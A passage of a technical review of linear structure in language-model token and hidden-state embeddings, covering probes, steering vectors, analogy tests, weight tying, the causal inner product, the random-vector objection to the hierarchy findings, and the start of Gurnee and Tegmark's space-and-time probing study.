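# Linear structure in the token and hidden-state embeddings of large language models

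## Where a model's embeddings can be read and what "linear" means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Every word or word fragment enters the network as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and each layer changes that vector. Researchers call these vectors embeddings, whether they come from the model's vocabulary tables or from one of its layers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equalled the step from "man" to "woman". Many papers have since looked for concepts, facts and relations that correspond to directions in embedding space.

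The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Part of the appeal is practical. If a concept has a direction, a single dot product can detect it, and adding the direction to a running model's vectors may change the output. But a claim about a direction is hard to interpret without knowing which vector the researcher took from the model, and "linear" can refer to at least three different claims.

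### One sentence through a transformer

Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, is a decoder transformer, meaning that each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Its tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 words and word fragments. If each word in the sentence "Dogs bark loudly" is one token, the model receives four tokens, because the tokenizer also adds a start token at the front.

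The input table has one row of 4,096 numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the model first looks up the four rows. At this stage, the vector for "bark" is the same whether the text is about dogs or trees.

Each of the four vectors then opens a residual stream, the running sum at one token position to which the layers add. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each adds to the sum twice. With h for the vector at one position:

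h ← h + attention(norm(h))

h ← h + feedforward(norm(h))

The attention block mixes in vectors from the same and earlier positions, with weights that depend on their content, so the vector at "bark" can come to carry information about dogs. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. In layers of the Llama 2 type, a normalization step precedes each block, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.transformer* shows. This step divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The block receives this normalized copy, while the running sum stays unnormalized and can change a good deal in length from layer to layer.

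After the last layer the model normalizes the running sum once more. Call the result z. The output table, or unembedding, again has one row per vocabulary entry, and the dot product of row u(y) with z is the score of token y as the next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(u(y)·z) / Σ exp(u(y′)·z), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

For two candidate tokens the sum cancels, and log P(y₁)/P(y₀) = z·(u(y₁) − u(y₀)). The log-odds between any two next tokens are therefore the dot product of z with a fixed vector, so a kind of linearity holds by construction at this one point in the network. The architecture does not guarantee the same for concepts in earlier layers.

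### Extraction points and layer numbers

Researchers can extract a vector at any step of this computation. The table lists the usual extraction points for a Llama-type model with L layers and their indices in the list of hidden states returned by Hugging Face's transformers library, which many researchers use to run open models.

| Extraction point | What the vector depends on | Entry in the list |
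|---|---|---|
| Row of the input table | One token, without context | 0 |
| Output of one attention or feed-forward block | What that block adds to the sum | None |
| Residual stream after layer k, for k from 1 to L − 1 | The token and the text before it | k |
| Residual stream after layer L, before the final normalization | The token and the text before it | None |
| The same vector after the final normalization | The token and the text before it | L |
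| Row of the output table | One token, as a candidate for the next position | None |

In the forum thread *Embeddings from llama2*, a user reported that a four-token input produced a list of 33 hidden states, the first with shape 1 × 4 × 4,096 (one text, four positions and 4,096 coordinates). The list has one more entry than the model has layers because the first entry is the embedding output, which no attention block has processed.

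Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked the code for the Llama and Qwen2 families and found that entries 1 to L − 1 of the list hold the raw residual stream, but entry L is taken after the final normalization. The raw sum after the last layer does not appear at all. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes the entries as the embedding output plus the output of each layer, which suggests that they are all the same kind of object, though it warns that in some models the last entry differs from the separate output named "last hidden state". In an earlier question, *Last layer hidden state*, a user who had got 13 entries from the 12 blocks of GPT-2 asked whether the last one came before or after the final normalization.

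A plot of some quantity by layer can therefore show a jump at the end that the last layer did not cause. Normalization can change the angles between vectors as well as their lengths, because its learned weights scale the coordinates by unequal amounts.

Papers also number layers differently. Tsatsos counts from 0, so his layer 17 is the residual stream after the eighteenth layer, or entry 18. His layer 27 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the final, normalized entry. The automatic search for the best layer picked it in one of the eight rounds of his evaluation.

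Normalization also complicates linear analysis because its divisor depends on the whole vector, so doubling one component of the residual stream does not double its effect on the next block. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removed every normalization layer from all the GPT-2 models by fine-tuning, and the prediction loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only about 0.03. In those models, fine-tuning can therefore replace most of what the non-linearity of normalization does. But GPT-2 is small and dates from 2019, and the result does not justify ignoring normalization in a model that still has it.

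### Pooling

A layer produces one vector per token, but most studies of whole texts need one vector per text. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one. Last-token pooling keeps the vector at the final position, which in a decoder model is the only position that can draw on the entire text. Mean pooling averages each coordinate over the positions, and max pooling takes the largest value of each coordinate. If a text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 4) and (3, 0), last-token pooling gives (3, 0), mean pooling gives (2, 2), and max pooling gives (3, 4).

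Mean pooling works well with linear methods because the dot product of a vector w with the average embedding equals the average of its dot products with the embeddings at each position. Max pooling lacks this property. Its result also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the space before pooling and rotating back afterward can give a different vector. Some methods average over only part of the prompt, such as the last eight tokens in Tsatsos.

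People used to older models such as BERT may mistakenly expect the first token's vector to summarize the text. BERT is an encoder in which every position can draw on every other, so the final vector of its special first token can serve as a summary. Hugging Face's "pooler output" is that vector after one more linear layer and a squashing function. The forum post *Getting the same embedding from llama 2 class token for any input* reports an identical vector at the first position in Llama 2 for every sentence, because that position holds the start token, which has nothing before it to draw on.

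### Three meanings of "linear"

The constant-offset claim is that h(y) − h(x) is about the same vector v for every pair of items x and y that differ in one particular respect, such as singular versus plural.

A property is linearly readable from an embedding h if some function w·h + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a number, gives the property's value. For a yes-or-no property, the function must instead be positive for one class and negative for the other.

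A weighted sum is a claim about what the hidden state consists of. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and aᵢ is a fixed representation vector for that feature.

Researchers often move from one of these claims to another without saying so, but one does not always imply another. Constant offsets do not imply readability. For example, two pairs on a number line, one at 0 and 1 and the other at 5 and 6, both have an offset of exactly 1, but no threshold puts 0 and 5 on one side and 1 and 6 on the other. Readability does not imply constant offsets either, because it requires only that a flat boundary separate two classes. The classes can have any shape, and the differences between matched items can point in many directions. A weighted sum does imply constant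 offsets, because the embeddings of two texts that differ only by one unit of feature i differ by exactly aᵢ. Whether a weighted sum implies readability depends on how many features share the space.

The standard tool for testing readability is the linear probe. The researcher leaves the model fixed, collects hidden states for texts with known labels, fits w and b on some of them and tests the probe on the rest. The probe's score depends only on the hidden state's component along w. Testing on held-out texts is essential because a linear function can usually fit any labelling, even a random one, when the vectors have many more coordinates than there are examples. Tsatsos, for instance, works with 450 prompts and vectors of at least 3,584 coordinates. A related worry is that the probe itself learns the task, so Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which compare the probe's accuracy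 with its accuracy on arbitrary labels. White and colleagues recovered sentence structure better with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones, so low accuracy from a linear probe does not show that the information is missing.

The mean difference v is the average vector of the texts that have a property minus the average vector of those that lack it, so it needs no fitting. Researchers use it as a detector by taking its dot product with new hidden states. They also use it for steering, which means adding some multiple αv to the hidden states during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The test must look at the output because, as Lee and colleagues show, adding αv raises the dot product with v by α‖v‖² as a matter of algebra, for any vector in any model.

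### A two-dimensional example

Garg and colleagues illustrate the weighted sum with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are not at right angles. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0), the vector for "happy" is (1, 1), and there is one text for each of the four combinations of the features being present or absent.

| Text | Hidden state | Score along the mean difference (1, 0) | Score of the probe (1, −1) |
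|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Cat only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Happy only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The two cat texts average (1.5, 0.5) and the other two average (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is (1, 0), the representation vector of "cat". It fails as a detector because a happy text without a cat and a cat text without happiness both score 1. The probe (1, −1) separates the classes perfectly because it is at right angles to the vector for "happy" and so ignores that feature. It is also the best probe, since it leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes, and it is at a 45° angle to the mean difference.

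For steering, the ranking is reversed, and the mean difference works better than the probe vector. Adding the mean difference to the happy text gives (2, 1), which is exactly the state of a happy text with a cat. Adding the probe vector gives (2, 0), which has two units of "cat" and no happiness.

The mean difference isolated the cat feature only because happiness was equally common in both groups. If three quarters of the cat texts are happy and only one quarter of the others, the mean difference becomes (1.5, 0.5) and tilts towards "happy", while the probe (1, −1) still reads "cat" without error. Such correlations are common in real collections of texts. The angle between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector can also be larger than the 45° in this example. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the two are almost at right angles. Their construction needs long vectors.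 If both vectors must have a length near one and the probe must read the feature accurately, their directions nearly coincide.

A layer needs more dimensions if linear probes must read its features than if the decoder may be non-linear. Suppose a model has m possible features and a text activates at most k of them. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a non-linear decoder can recover every feature from a weighted sum in about k·log(m/k) dimensions. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that the requirement is at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) and that k²·log m suffices, both up to constants that depend on the permitted error. Linear probes need more dimensions because each active feature adds a small error to the probes of the others. Up to k of these errors can add up, so each must stay below about 1/k of the permitted error. Doubling the number of active features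 therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed in the non-linear case and nearly quadruples them in the linear one. The requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of possible features, so a layer can still hold far more readable features than it has coordinates, provided that few are active at once. Because the constants are unspecified, the theorem doesn't give a feature count for a model of width 4,096.

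### What a claim of linearity has to state

Given so many extraction points and meanings, Lee and colleagues argue that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose that every claim name a model, a location in it, a feature and a distribution of data. The feature comes with correct labels y(x), a measure of error ℓ and a tolerance ε. It is linearly represented at that location if some W and b satisfy

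E[ ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ] ≤ ε

on average over the data. When the error is simply the share of wrong classifications, a tolerance of 0.05 demands 95% accuracy. The formula makes the claim refutable, though only if the researcher fixes ε before looking at the result.

Each of the four items can change the conclusion. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% on one test of word analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. The feature "gender" means the contrast between masculine and feminine nouns in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another. Location causes the most trouble, because the best-known theoretical arguments for linearity start from the softmax formula above and so cover only the vector just before the output table, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem and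 object to papers that cite the theory to support a method applied in the middle layers.

A claim must also state whether the feature is only readable or also used by the model. The inequality covers only readability. A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output, and no probe can rule this out, however accurate it is. To show that a model uses a feature, Lee and colleagues require a specified intervention on the hidden state, such as adding a direction, and a matching change in the output. In the example above, the probe would show whether "cat" is readable, but only running the model with (1, 0) added could show whether that direction affects the later layers.

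Much of the literature makes a looser claim. Lee and colleagues adopt Lewis Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. The strong form holds that all features a network uses are linear directions. One clear counterexample refutes it, and Lee and colleagues count several, including days of the week that lie on a circle. The weak form holds only that some features are linear directions, so finding a curved feature does not refute it. Refuting it would require examining every feature of every model, and new models keep appearing.

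A single well-documented direction seems enough to prove the weak form of the hypothesis. But the weak form is useless as a premise, because a sentiment direction in one model gives no assurance about truthfulness in another. A substantial fraction of the papers that Lee and colleagues sorted still use the hypothesis this way, to justify applying linear tools to a feature and a layer that nobody has tested. Lee and colleagues' own formulation also has a drawback, since it replaces one sweeping hypothesis with a very large number of small ones. They concede that no one can yet explain why some combinations of model, location, feature and data turn out to be linear and others do not.

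## Word pairs in the input and output tables

The search for linear structure began with single words. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in 2013 that the vector difference between "man" and "woman" matches the one between "king" and "queen". If so, king − man + woman should lie close to "queen", and the analogy test is based on this prediction.

### The analogy test

An analogy question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?" To answer it, the researcher computes

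q = e(b) − e(a) + e(c)

where e(w) is the embedding of the word w, and ranks the vocabulary by cosine similarity to q, the cosine of the angle between each word's vector and q. The answer is correct only if the expected word comes first. Researchers usually remove a, b and c from the ranking beforehand, because q often lies closest to one of the words that went into it.

When the words in the question are excluded as answers, a correct answer is weaker evidence than it seems. "King" and "queen" occur in similar texts and have similar vectors anyway. If the step from "man" to "woman" is short, adding it to "king" gives a vector q that is still near "king", and "queen" may then be the closest remaining word whichever way the step points. A wrong answer can also be weak evidence, since some questions have several reasonable answers.

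This helps to explain why GloVe's score on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016, was less than half its score on an earlier test. BATS spreads its questions evenly over 40 relations. These include inflections ("accept" and "accepts"), facts such as capitals, word formation ("accept" and "acceptable"), and loose relations such as a thing and its parts ("bus" and "seats"). A bus has many parts, so no single step leads from a thing to its part.

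The original example works only moderately well in the input table of a decoder language model. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed king − man + woman and excluded every token containing "king", "woman" or "women" from the ranking. "Queen" was among the 40 nearest tokens but did not come first. Guha takes this as support for the linear representation hypothesis. A top-40 rank is far better than chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but "queen" would probably rank high among the neighbours of "king" even without subtracting "man" and adding "woman".

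### Tied and untied tables

A language model can have two vectors for "king", one row in the input table and one in the output table. The model compares the output row with the final hidden state. Models with tied tables use one matrix for both, while untied models learn two. Press and Wolf showed in 2017 that tying improved recurrent models while saving parameters. The saving matters most in small models. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the two tables hold 73.4% of parameters at the smallest size (70 million) and about 9.2% at 2.8 billion. GPT-2 and Gemma tie their tables, while Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 don't. The Qwen3 family ties them up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion.

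Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured how tying affects the vectors. They compared a tied and an untied training run of the open model OLMo-1B, and compared the untied Pythia-2.8B with GPT-Neo-2.7B, a tied model trained on the same text collection. For each pair of tables, they averaged the cosine similarity between each token's two vectors, first with the vectors unchanged, then after the best-fitting rotation and after the best-fitting linear map.

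| Tables compared | As they stand | After rotation | After linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: untied input, untied output | 0.012 | 0.440 | 0.574 |
| OLMo: untied output, tied | 0.014 | 0.669 | 0.719 |
| OLMo: untied input, tied | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| Pythia: untied input, untied output | −0.001 | 0.456 | 0.518 |
| Pythia untied output, GPT-Neo tied | 0.001 | 0.507 | 0.637 |
| Pythia untied input, GPT-Neo tied | 0.000 | 0.376 | 0.507 |

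In both untied models, a token's input vector is almost at right angles to its output vector. The two tables still share structure, because a rotation raises the average similarity to about 0.45. Part of that rise would appear even for unrelated tables, since a rotation in 2,000 dimensions has about two million free parameters. But the fits to the tied table all have the same number of free parameters, and the output table always fits better than the input table. A tied table therefore resembles an output table more than an input table. The OLMo comparison is confounded because the two runs used different versions of the training data.

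The shared table's bias toward the output side arises early in training. Every row of the output table enters the softmax sum at every prediction, whereas an input row receives a learning signal only when its token occurs in the text. After 20,000 steps of the untied OLMo run, the output vectors had changed more than the input vectors, with an average cosine similarity to their random starting values of about 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input vectors. In the tied run, the signal from the output side dominated the shared table during this early phase. When Lopardo and colleagues scaled up the signal from the input side, the bias shrank, which is good evidence that the imbalance between the two signals causes it.

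Tying also makes the model's final output harder to predict from its first layers. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear translator at each layer to predict the final next-token distribution from the hidden state. At the input layer, the remaining error was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one.

### Why training does not fix the angles

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built a theory of word pairs for the output table. They define a concept as anything that can change while the rest of the output stays the same. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, and "king" and the French "roi" differ in language. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The changes from English to French and from English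 to Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot undergo both at once.

As before, let u(y) be the output row of token y and z the final hidden state after normalization. A concept W has an output direction g if, for every word pair (y₀, y₁) that differs only in W,

u(y₁) − u(y₀) = α·g, with α > 0.

The factor α may differ from pair to pair, so this condition is weaker than a constant offset. The log-odds between the two words are z·(u(y₁) − u(y₀)) = α·(z·g), so we can use the same vector g to read the concept from the hidden state for every pair, without fitting a probe. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up gender, but the difference between the vectors for an English word and its French translation would not.

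It is tempting to go further and ask for the angle between the gender direction and the language direction. Park and colleagues prove that training does not determine it. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector b, and replace

u(y) by A·u(y) + b, and z by (A⁻¹)ᵀ·z.

The new score of token y is

(A·u(y) + b)·((A⁻¹)ᵀz) = u(y)·z + b·((A⁻¹)ᵀz).

A cancels, and the last term drops out of the softmax because it is the same for every token. The probabilities are therefore unchanged, and so is the training loss, which depends only on them.

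For example, in two dimensions, let the gender direction be (1, 0), the language direction (0, 1) and the hidden state (2, 3). The readings are then 2 for gender and 3 for language. If A leaves (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), the hidden state becomes (2, 1). The readings are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the directions has shrunk from 90° to 45°.

If the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", the two steps remain parallel after applying any A. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, reports a more general theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. Claims about parallel differences are therefore more reliable than claims about angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) uses this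 distinction to classify versions of the hypothesis by which representations they treat as the same.

Models with similar losses differ in the geometry of their output tables. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* and measured the effective rank of each output table, which is high when the table's variation spreads evenly over many directions. Among models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40 to 80. Larger batches raised it, and weakening weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered it considerably.

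### The causal inner product

If the ordinary dot product is arbitrary, another inner product may be more meaningful. Park and colleagues look for one in which separable concepts are at right angles, and they derive it from the requirements for steering.

Let s be a vector that steers concept W when a researcher adds it to z. Adding s changes the log-odds of any word pair by s·(u(y₁) − u(y₀)). It should raise the odds for W and leave every separable concept Z alone, so

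s·g(W) > 0 and s·g(Z) = 0.

The vector used to steer a concept can therefore differ from the one used to read it, as in the example of the cat and the happy text. One could look for s directly by subtracting the hidden state of "He is the monarch of England," from that of "She is the monarch of England,". But sentence pairs that change only the target concept are hard to find.

An inner product has the form ⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀMg′, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. It is the ordinary dot product when M is the identity matrix. Suppose some M makes ⟨g(W), g(Z)⟩ zero for all separable concepts W and Z. Then M·g(W) has a dot product of zero with every such g(Z) and a positive one with g(W). This meets both requirements for s, so M converts the reading vector g(W) into the steering vector s = M·g(W).

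To find M without first measuring thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues add an assumption. Draw a word at random from the vocabulary. Learning that it is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore assume that the steering vectors of separable concepts have uncorrelated dot products with a random output row. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the output rows, this means

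0 = s(W)ᵀ Σ s(Z) = g(W)ᵀ M Σ M g(Z).

With M = Σ⁻¹, the product MΣM is simply M, and the condition turns into the orthogonality that M was supposed to deliver. The causal inner product is then

⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g′.

Whitening the output table and then taking ordinary dot products gives the same result. Whitening multiplies every output row by Σ^(−1/2) so that the table varies equally in all directions. The matrix A no longer affects the result, because it changes Σ into AΣAᵀ and cancels out of (Ag)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ag′). In the example above, the gender and language directions are again at right angles if the table varied equally and without correlation along both axes before A was applied.

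The derivation allows other choices of M. For vectors with d coordinates, the conditions leave d numbers free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them. The proof also assumes that there are as many mutually separable concepts as coordinates, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B.

### Twenty-seven relations in Llama 2

Park and colleagues collected 641 word pairs for 27 relations, most of them from BATS, and looked up the words in the output table of Llama 2 7B. The number of pairs per relation ranged from 63 for singular and plural to 4 for pronouns and possessives such as "he" and "his". Male and female had 11 pairs. Both words had to be single tokens, which excluded "princess", because the tokenizer splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some single-token words are also fragments of other words. For example, the French words "bas" and "est" are also fragments of English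 words such as "basalt" and "estuary", so their vectors mix the two uses.

Park and colleagues defined each relation's direction as the average difference over its word pairs. They then projected each pair's difference onto the direction computed from the other pairs, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 relations, the real pairs aligned with the direction much better than the random ones. The exception was the thing-to-part relation, which had 13 pairs. These results don't conflict with GloVe's poor score on BATS, because this test is easier. A pair only has to align with the common direction better than random pairs do, whereas an analogy question is answered correctly only if one exact word ranks first.

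The causal inner products between different relations were mostly close to zero. The exceptions were usually plausible, such as those between related verb forms or between language pairs. Capitalization also had a noticeable product with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar capitalization rules.

The ordinary dot product also did surprisingly well in Llama 2, where it put most separable concepts nearly at right angles. Its clearest failure was the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts until Park and colleagues switched to the causal product. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary product did not capture the semantic structure, but the causal product did. Gemma uses the same table for input and output, and Park and colleagues suggest that this makes the origin of its output vectors meaningful.

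They next applied the word directions to hidden states, using about 200 passages each from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The dot product of each passage's final hidden state with the direction from French to Spanish words was mostly negative for the French passages and positive for the Spanish ones, although they had not fitted the direction to the passages. The direction from male to female words did not separate the French passages from the Spanish ones. A direction from the output table can therefore act as a linear probe on whole contexts.

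To steer the model, Park and colleagues converted the male-to-female direction with Σ⁻¹ and added α times the result to the final hidden states of 15 prompts that the model would complete with "king". The most likely next token changed as follows in three of them.

| Prompt | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
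| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

("Em" is the start of words such as "emperor".) The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose linearly with α, while those of the capitalized "King" over "king" barely moved. The linearity follows from the softmax formula, whatever vector one adds. The experiment shows that the slope was large for the intended contrast and close to zero for capitalization. It changes the last vector before the output table, so no layer processes the altered state.

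### Categories and hierarchies

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to features such as "animal" that, unlike "male", have no natural opposite. It represents each of these features as a vector whose length matters as well as its direction. After whitening, the vector for "animal" should have about the same positive dot product with every animal word and a dot product of about zero with all other words. The vectors for a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish are then the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which is a triangle when there are three categories.

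The main theorem links hierarchy to right angles. Because every mammal is an animal,

v(animal)·(v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

The step from "animal" to "mammal" narrows down the kind of animal without changing the "animal" component, so it is at right angles to v(animal). The same is true of the step from "animal" to "bird", and therefore of the step from "mammal" to "bird". Park and colleagues estimated vectors in Gemma and Llama 3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups nouns under more general ones, and report that the vectors fit the theorem.

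Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that this approach treats a category as only a list of its members. He describes "bird" by attributes such as having feathers and laying eggs. Each attribute is a direction with a threshold that divides the space in two, and the category is the region on the correct side of every threshold. This gives intersections and unions of categories a geometric counterpart. Xiong tested the idea on five areas of WordNet using attribute labels from GPT-4o, so his ground truth comes partly from another model.

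### How next-token training could produce parallel differences

The results so far do not explain why word differences should be parallel. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) derives this parallelism from a simplified model of language, in which a list of yes-or-no concepts determines the next token. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves the gender open, so "king" and "queen" are both possible.

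One argument assumes that the model gives the same log-odds k for a concept in every context that leaves the concept open, whatever the other concepts are. Then z·Δ = k, where z is the context vector and Δ is the difference between the output vectors of any word pair for that concept. Two pairs with differences Δ and Δ′ therefore satisfy z·(Δ − Δ′) = 0 in every such context, so Δ and Δ′ can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these context vectors. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent. Jiang and colleagues admit that it is a strict demand on real language.

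Their main argument therefore uses contexts that settle the concept. If z₁ is the hidden state of a context that requires a woman and z₀ that of one that requires a man, the wrong word should have a probability of zero in each. Training then has to make z₁·Δ very large and z₀·Δ very negative, and the relevant part of the loss is

exp(−z₁·Δ) + exp(z₀·Δ).

This is the loss of a linear classifier that separates z₁ from z₀ with the weight vector Δ. Earlier work on optimization showed that gradient descent on such a loss converges towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. Since the same z₁ and z₀ appear in the loss of every word pair, all the differences Δ converge towards the same direction. If the hidden states are trained at the same time, starting from orthogonal vectors of equal length, Δ also aligns with z₁ − z₀. The reading and steering directions then coincide,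 which could explain why the ordinary dot product works so well in Llama 2 even though the loss does not favour it.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. To test Llama 2, Jiang and colleagues took sentences from translated books, averaged the differences between the hidden states of the two language versions, and compared the averages with the 27 word directions of Park and colleagues. The difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned best with related language directions, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. The theorem covers only a small part of the training problem. It also treats each context as a free vector, ignoring the layers that compute it, and assumes that the value of every concept can be determined from a token.

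Both theories cover only the final hidden state, not those from earlier layers. A vector from a middle layer still has to pass through attention and feed-forward blocks, so its dot product with the difference between two words' output vectors is not a log-odds. Neither theory covers the input table, so in an untied model they cannot explain why king − man + woman works there.

### The random-vector objection

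Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine similarity averages zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√d. For the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, that deviation is about 0.016, or an angle within one degree of 90°. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality and polytopes in both Park papers should be expected by default, especially after whitening.

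Golechha and colleagues start with an artificial vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space with at least six dimensions. Whitening can then make all six vectors exactly orthogonal. A made-up category "blegg" contains a, b and c, and its subcategory "lant" contains only a. If each category's vector is the average of its members, blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from blegg to lant is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the hierarchy theorem holds exactly even though the hierarchy has no meaning. A real vocabulary has more tokens than the space has dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the vectors orthogonal, but Golechha and colleagues expect most of them to be nearly orthogonal.

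The original code produced the same right angles and polytopes for random categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", as it did for animals. It also produced them for real categories in a random, untrained output table. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The polytopes are no more surprising than the right angles, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the solid formed by a few others.

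According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues responded to an early version of the objection to the 2023 results by pointing to the hierarchy theorem, where the near-zero value involves a difference of vectors. The cosine similarity between v(mammal) − v(animal) and v(animal) is close to zero, but it is about −0.7 if one replaces v(animal) with a random vector r of the same length as v(mammal). Real hierarchies therefore do differ from random pairs. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial because v(mammal)·r is about zero. The dot product of v(mammal) − r and r is then about −‖r‖², which shows only that r has nonzero length.

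The invented bleggs suggest a fairer control, in which the false parent also contains the members of its false child. A reader who commented on the objection made a similar point about the published figure for animals and mammals. The calculation of the animal direction had included the mammal words, so they were bound to score high on it. The random categories of Golechha and colleagues have the same overlap and give the same result, so the right angles in the hierarchy are poor evidence that the model has learned it.

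The objection is much weaker for the large products. If word differences were random, the 11 steps from male to female would be nearly orthogonal to one another instead of sharing a direction, and a direction taken from French and Spanish word pairs would not sort Wikipedia passages by language. The objection is stronger for near-zero products, because even in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, concepts ended up almost orthogonal whether or not they depended on each other. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the causal inner product to language concepts, still treats values near zero as a sign of approximate separability. That interpretation needs a comparison with made-up concepts, which also give values near zero.

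## Places, dates and facts read at the end of a name

Most names span several tokens, so no single row of a vocabulary table stands for "Los Angeles" or "Miles Davis". Researchers who study named things therefore read hidden states, usually the one at the name's last token. In a decoder model, this is the first position that can draw on the whole name. The hidden state at "Los", for example, is the same at every layer whether "Angeles" or "Alamos" comes next.

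Meng and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT models hold factual associations in the middle layers, also at the last token of the subject. In 2023, Geva and colleagues described how models recall these facts. Feed-forward blocks first add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at that token. Information about the relation, such as "plays the", then reaches the end of the prompt, where attention heads extract the matching attribute.

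The last few tokens of a name can also evoke something else that shares them. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) decoded what the open model OLMo 3 7B associates with various names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm with a reputation in digital whistleblowing is also called Thommessen. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top associations included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control.

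### A map of the world in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from language models. They collected places with their coordinates, and people, works and news headlines with their dates. They left out obscure entries, such as world places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They also changed names like "Dallas County, Iowa" to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of a state.

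They ran every name through the three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and through six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion. After each layer, they saved the residual stream at the last token. For n names and hidden states with d coordinates, this gives an n × d matrix A for each layer. A second matrix Y holds the latitudes and longitudes, or the dates. The linear probe is a ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimize

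‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The probe minimizes ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where the first term is the squared error and the second penalizes large weights. The solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. Without the penalty, the probe for the largest model could memorize many of the training names, because it has 8,192 weights for each predicted number.

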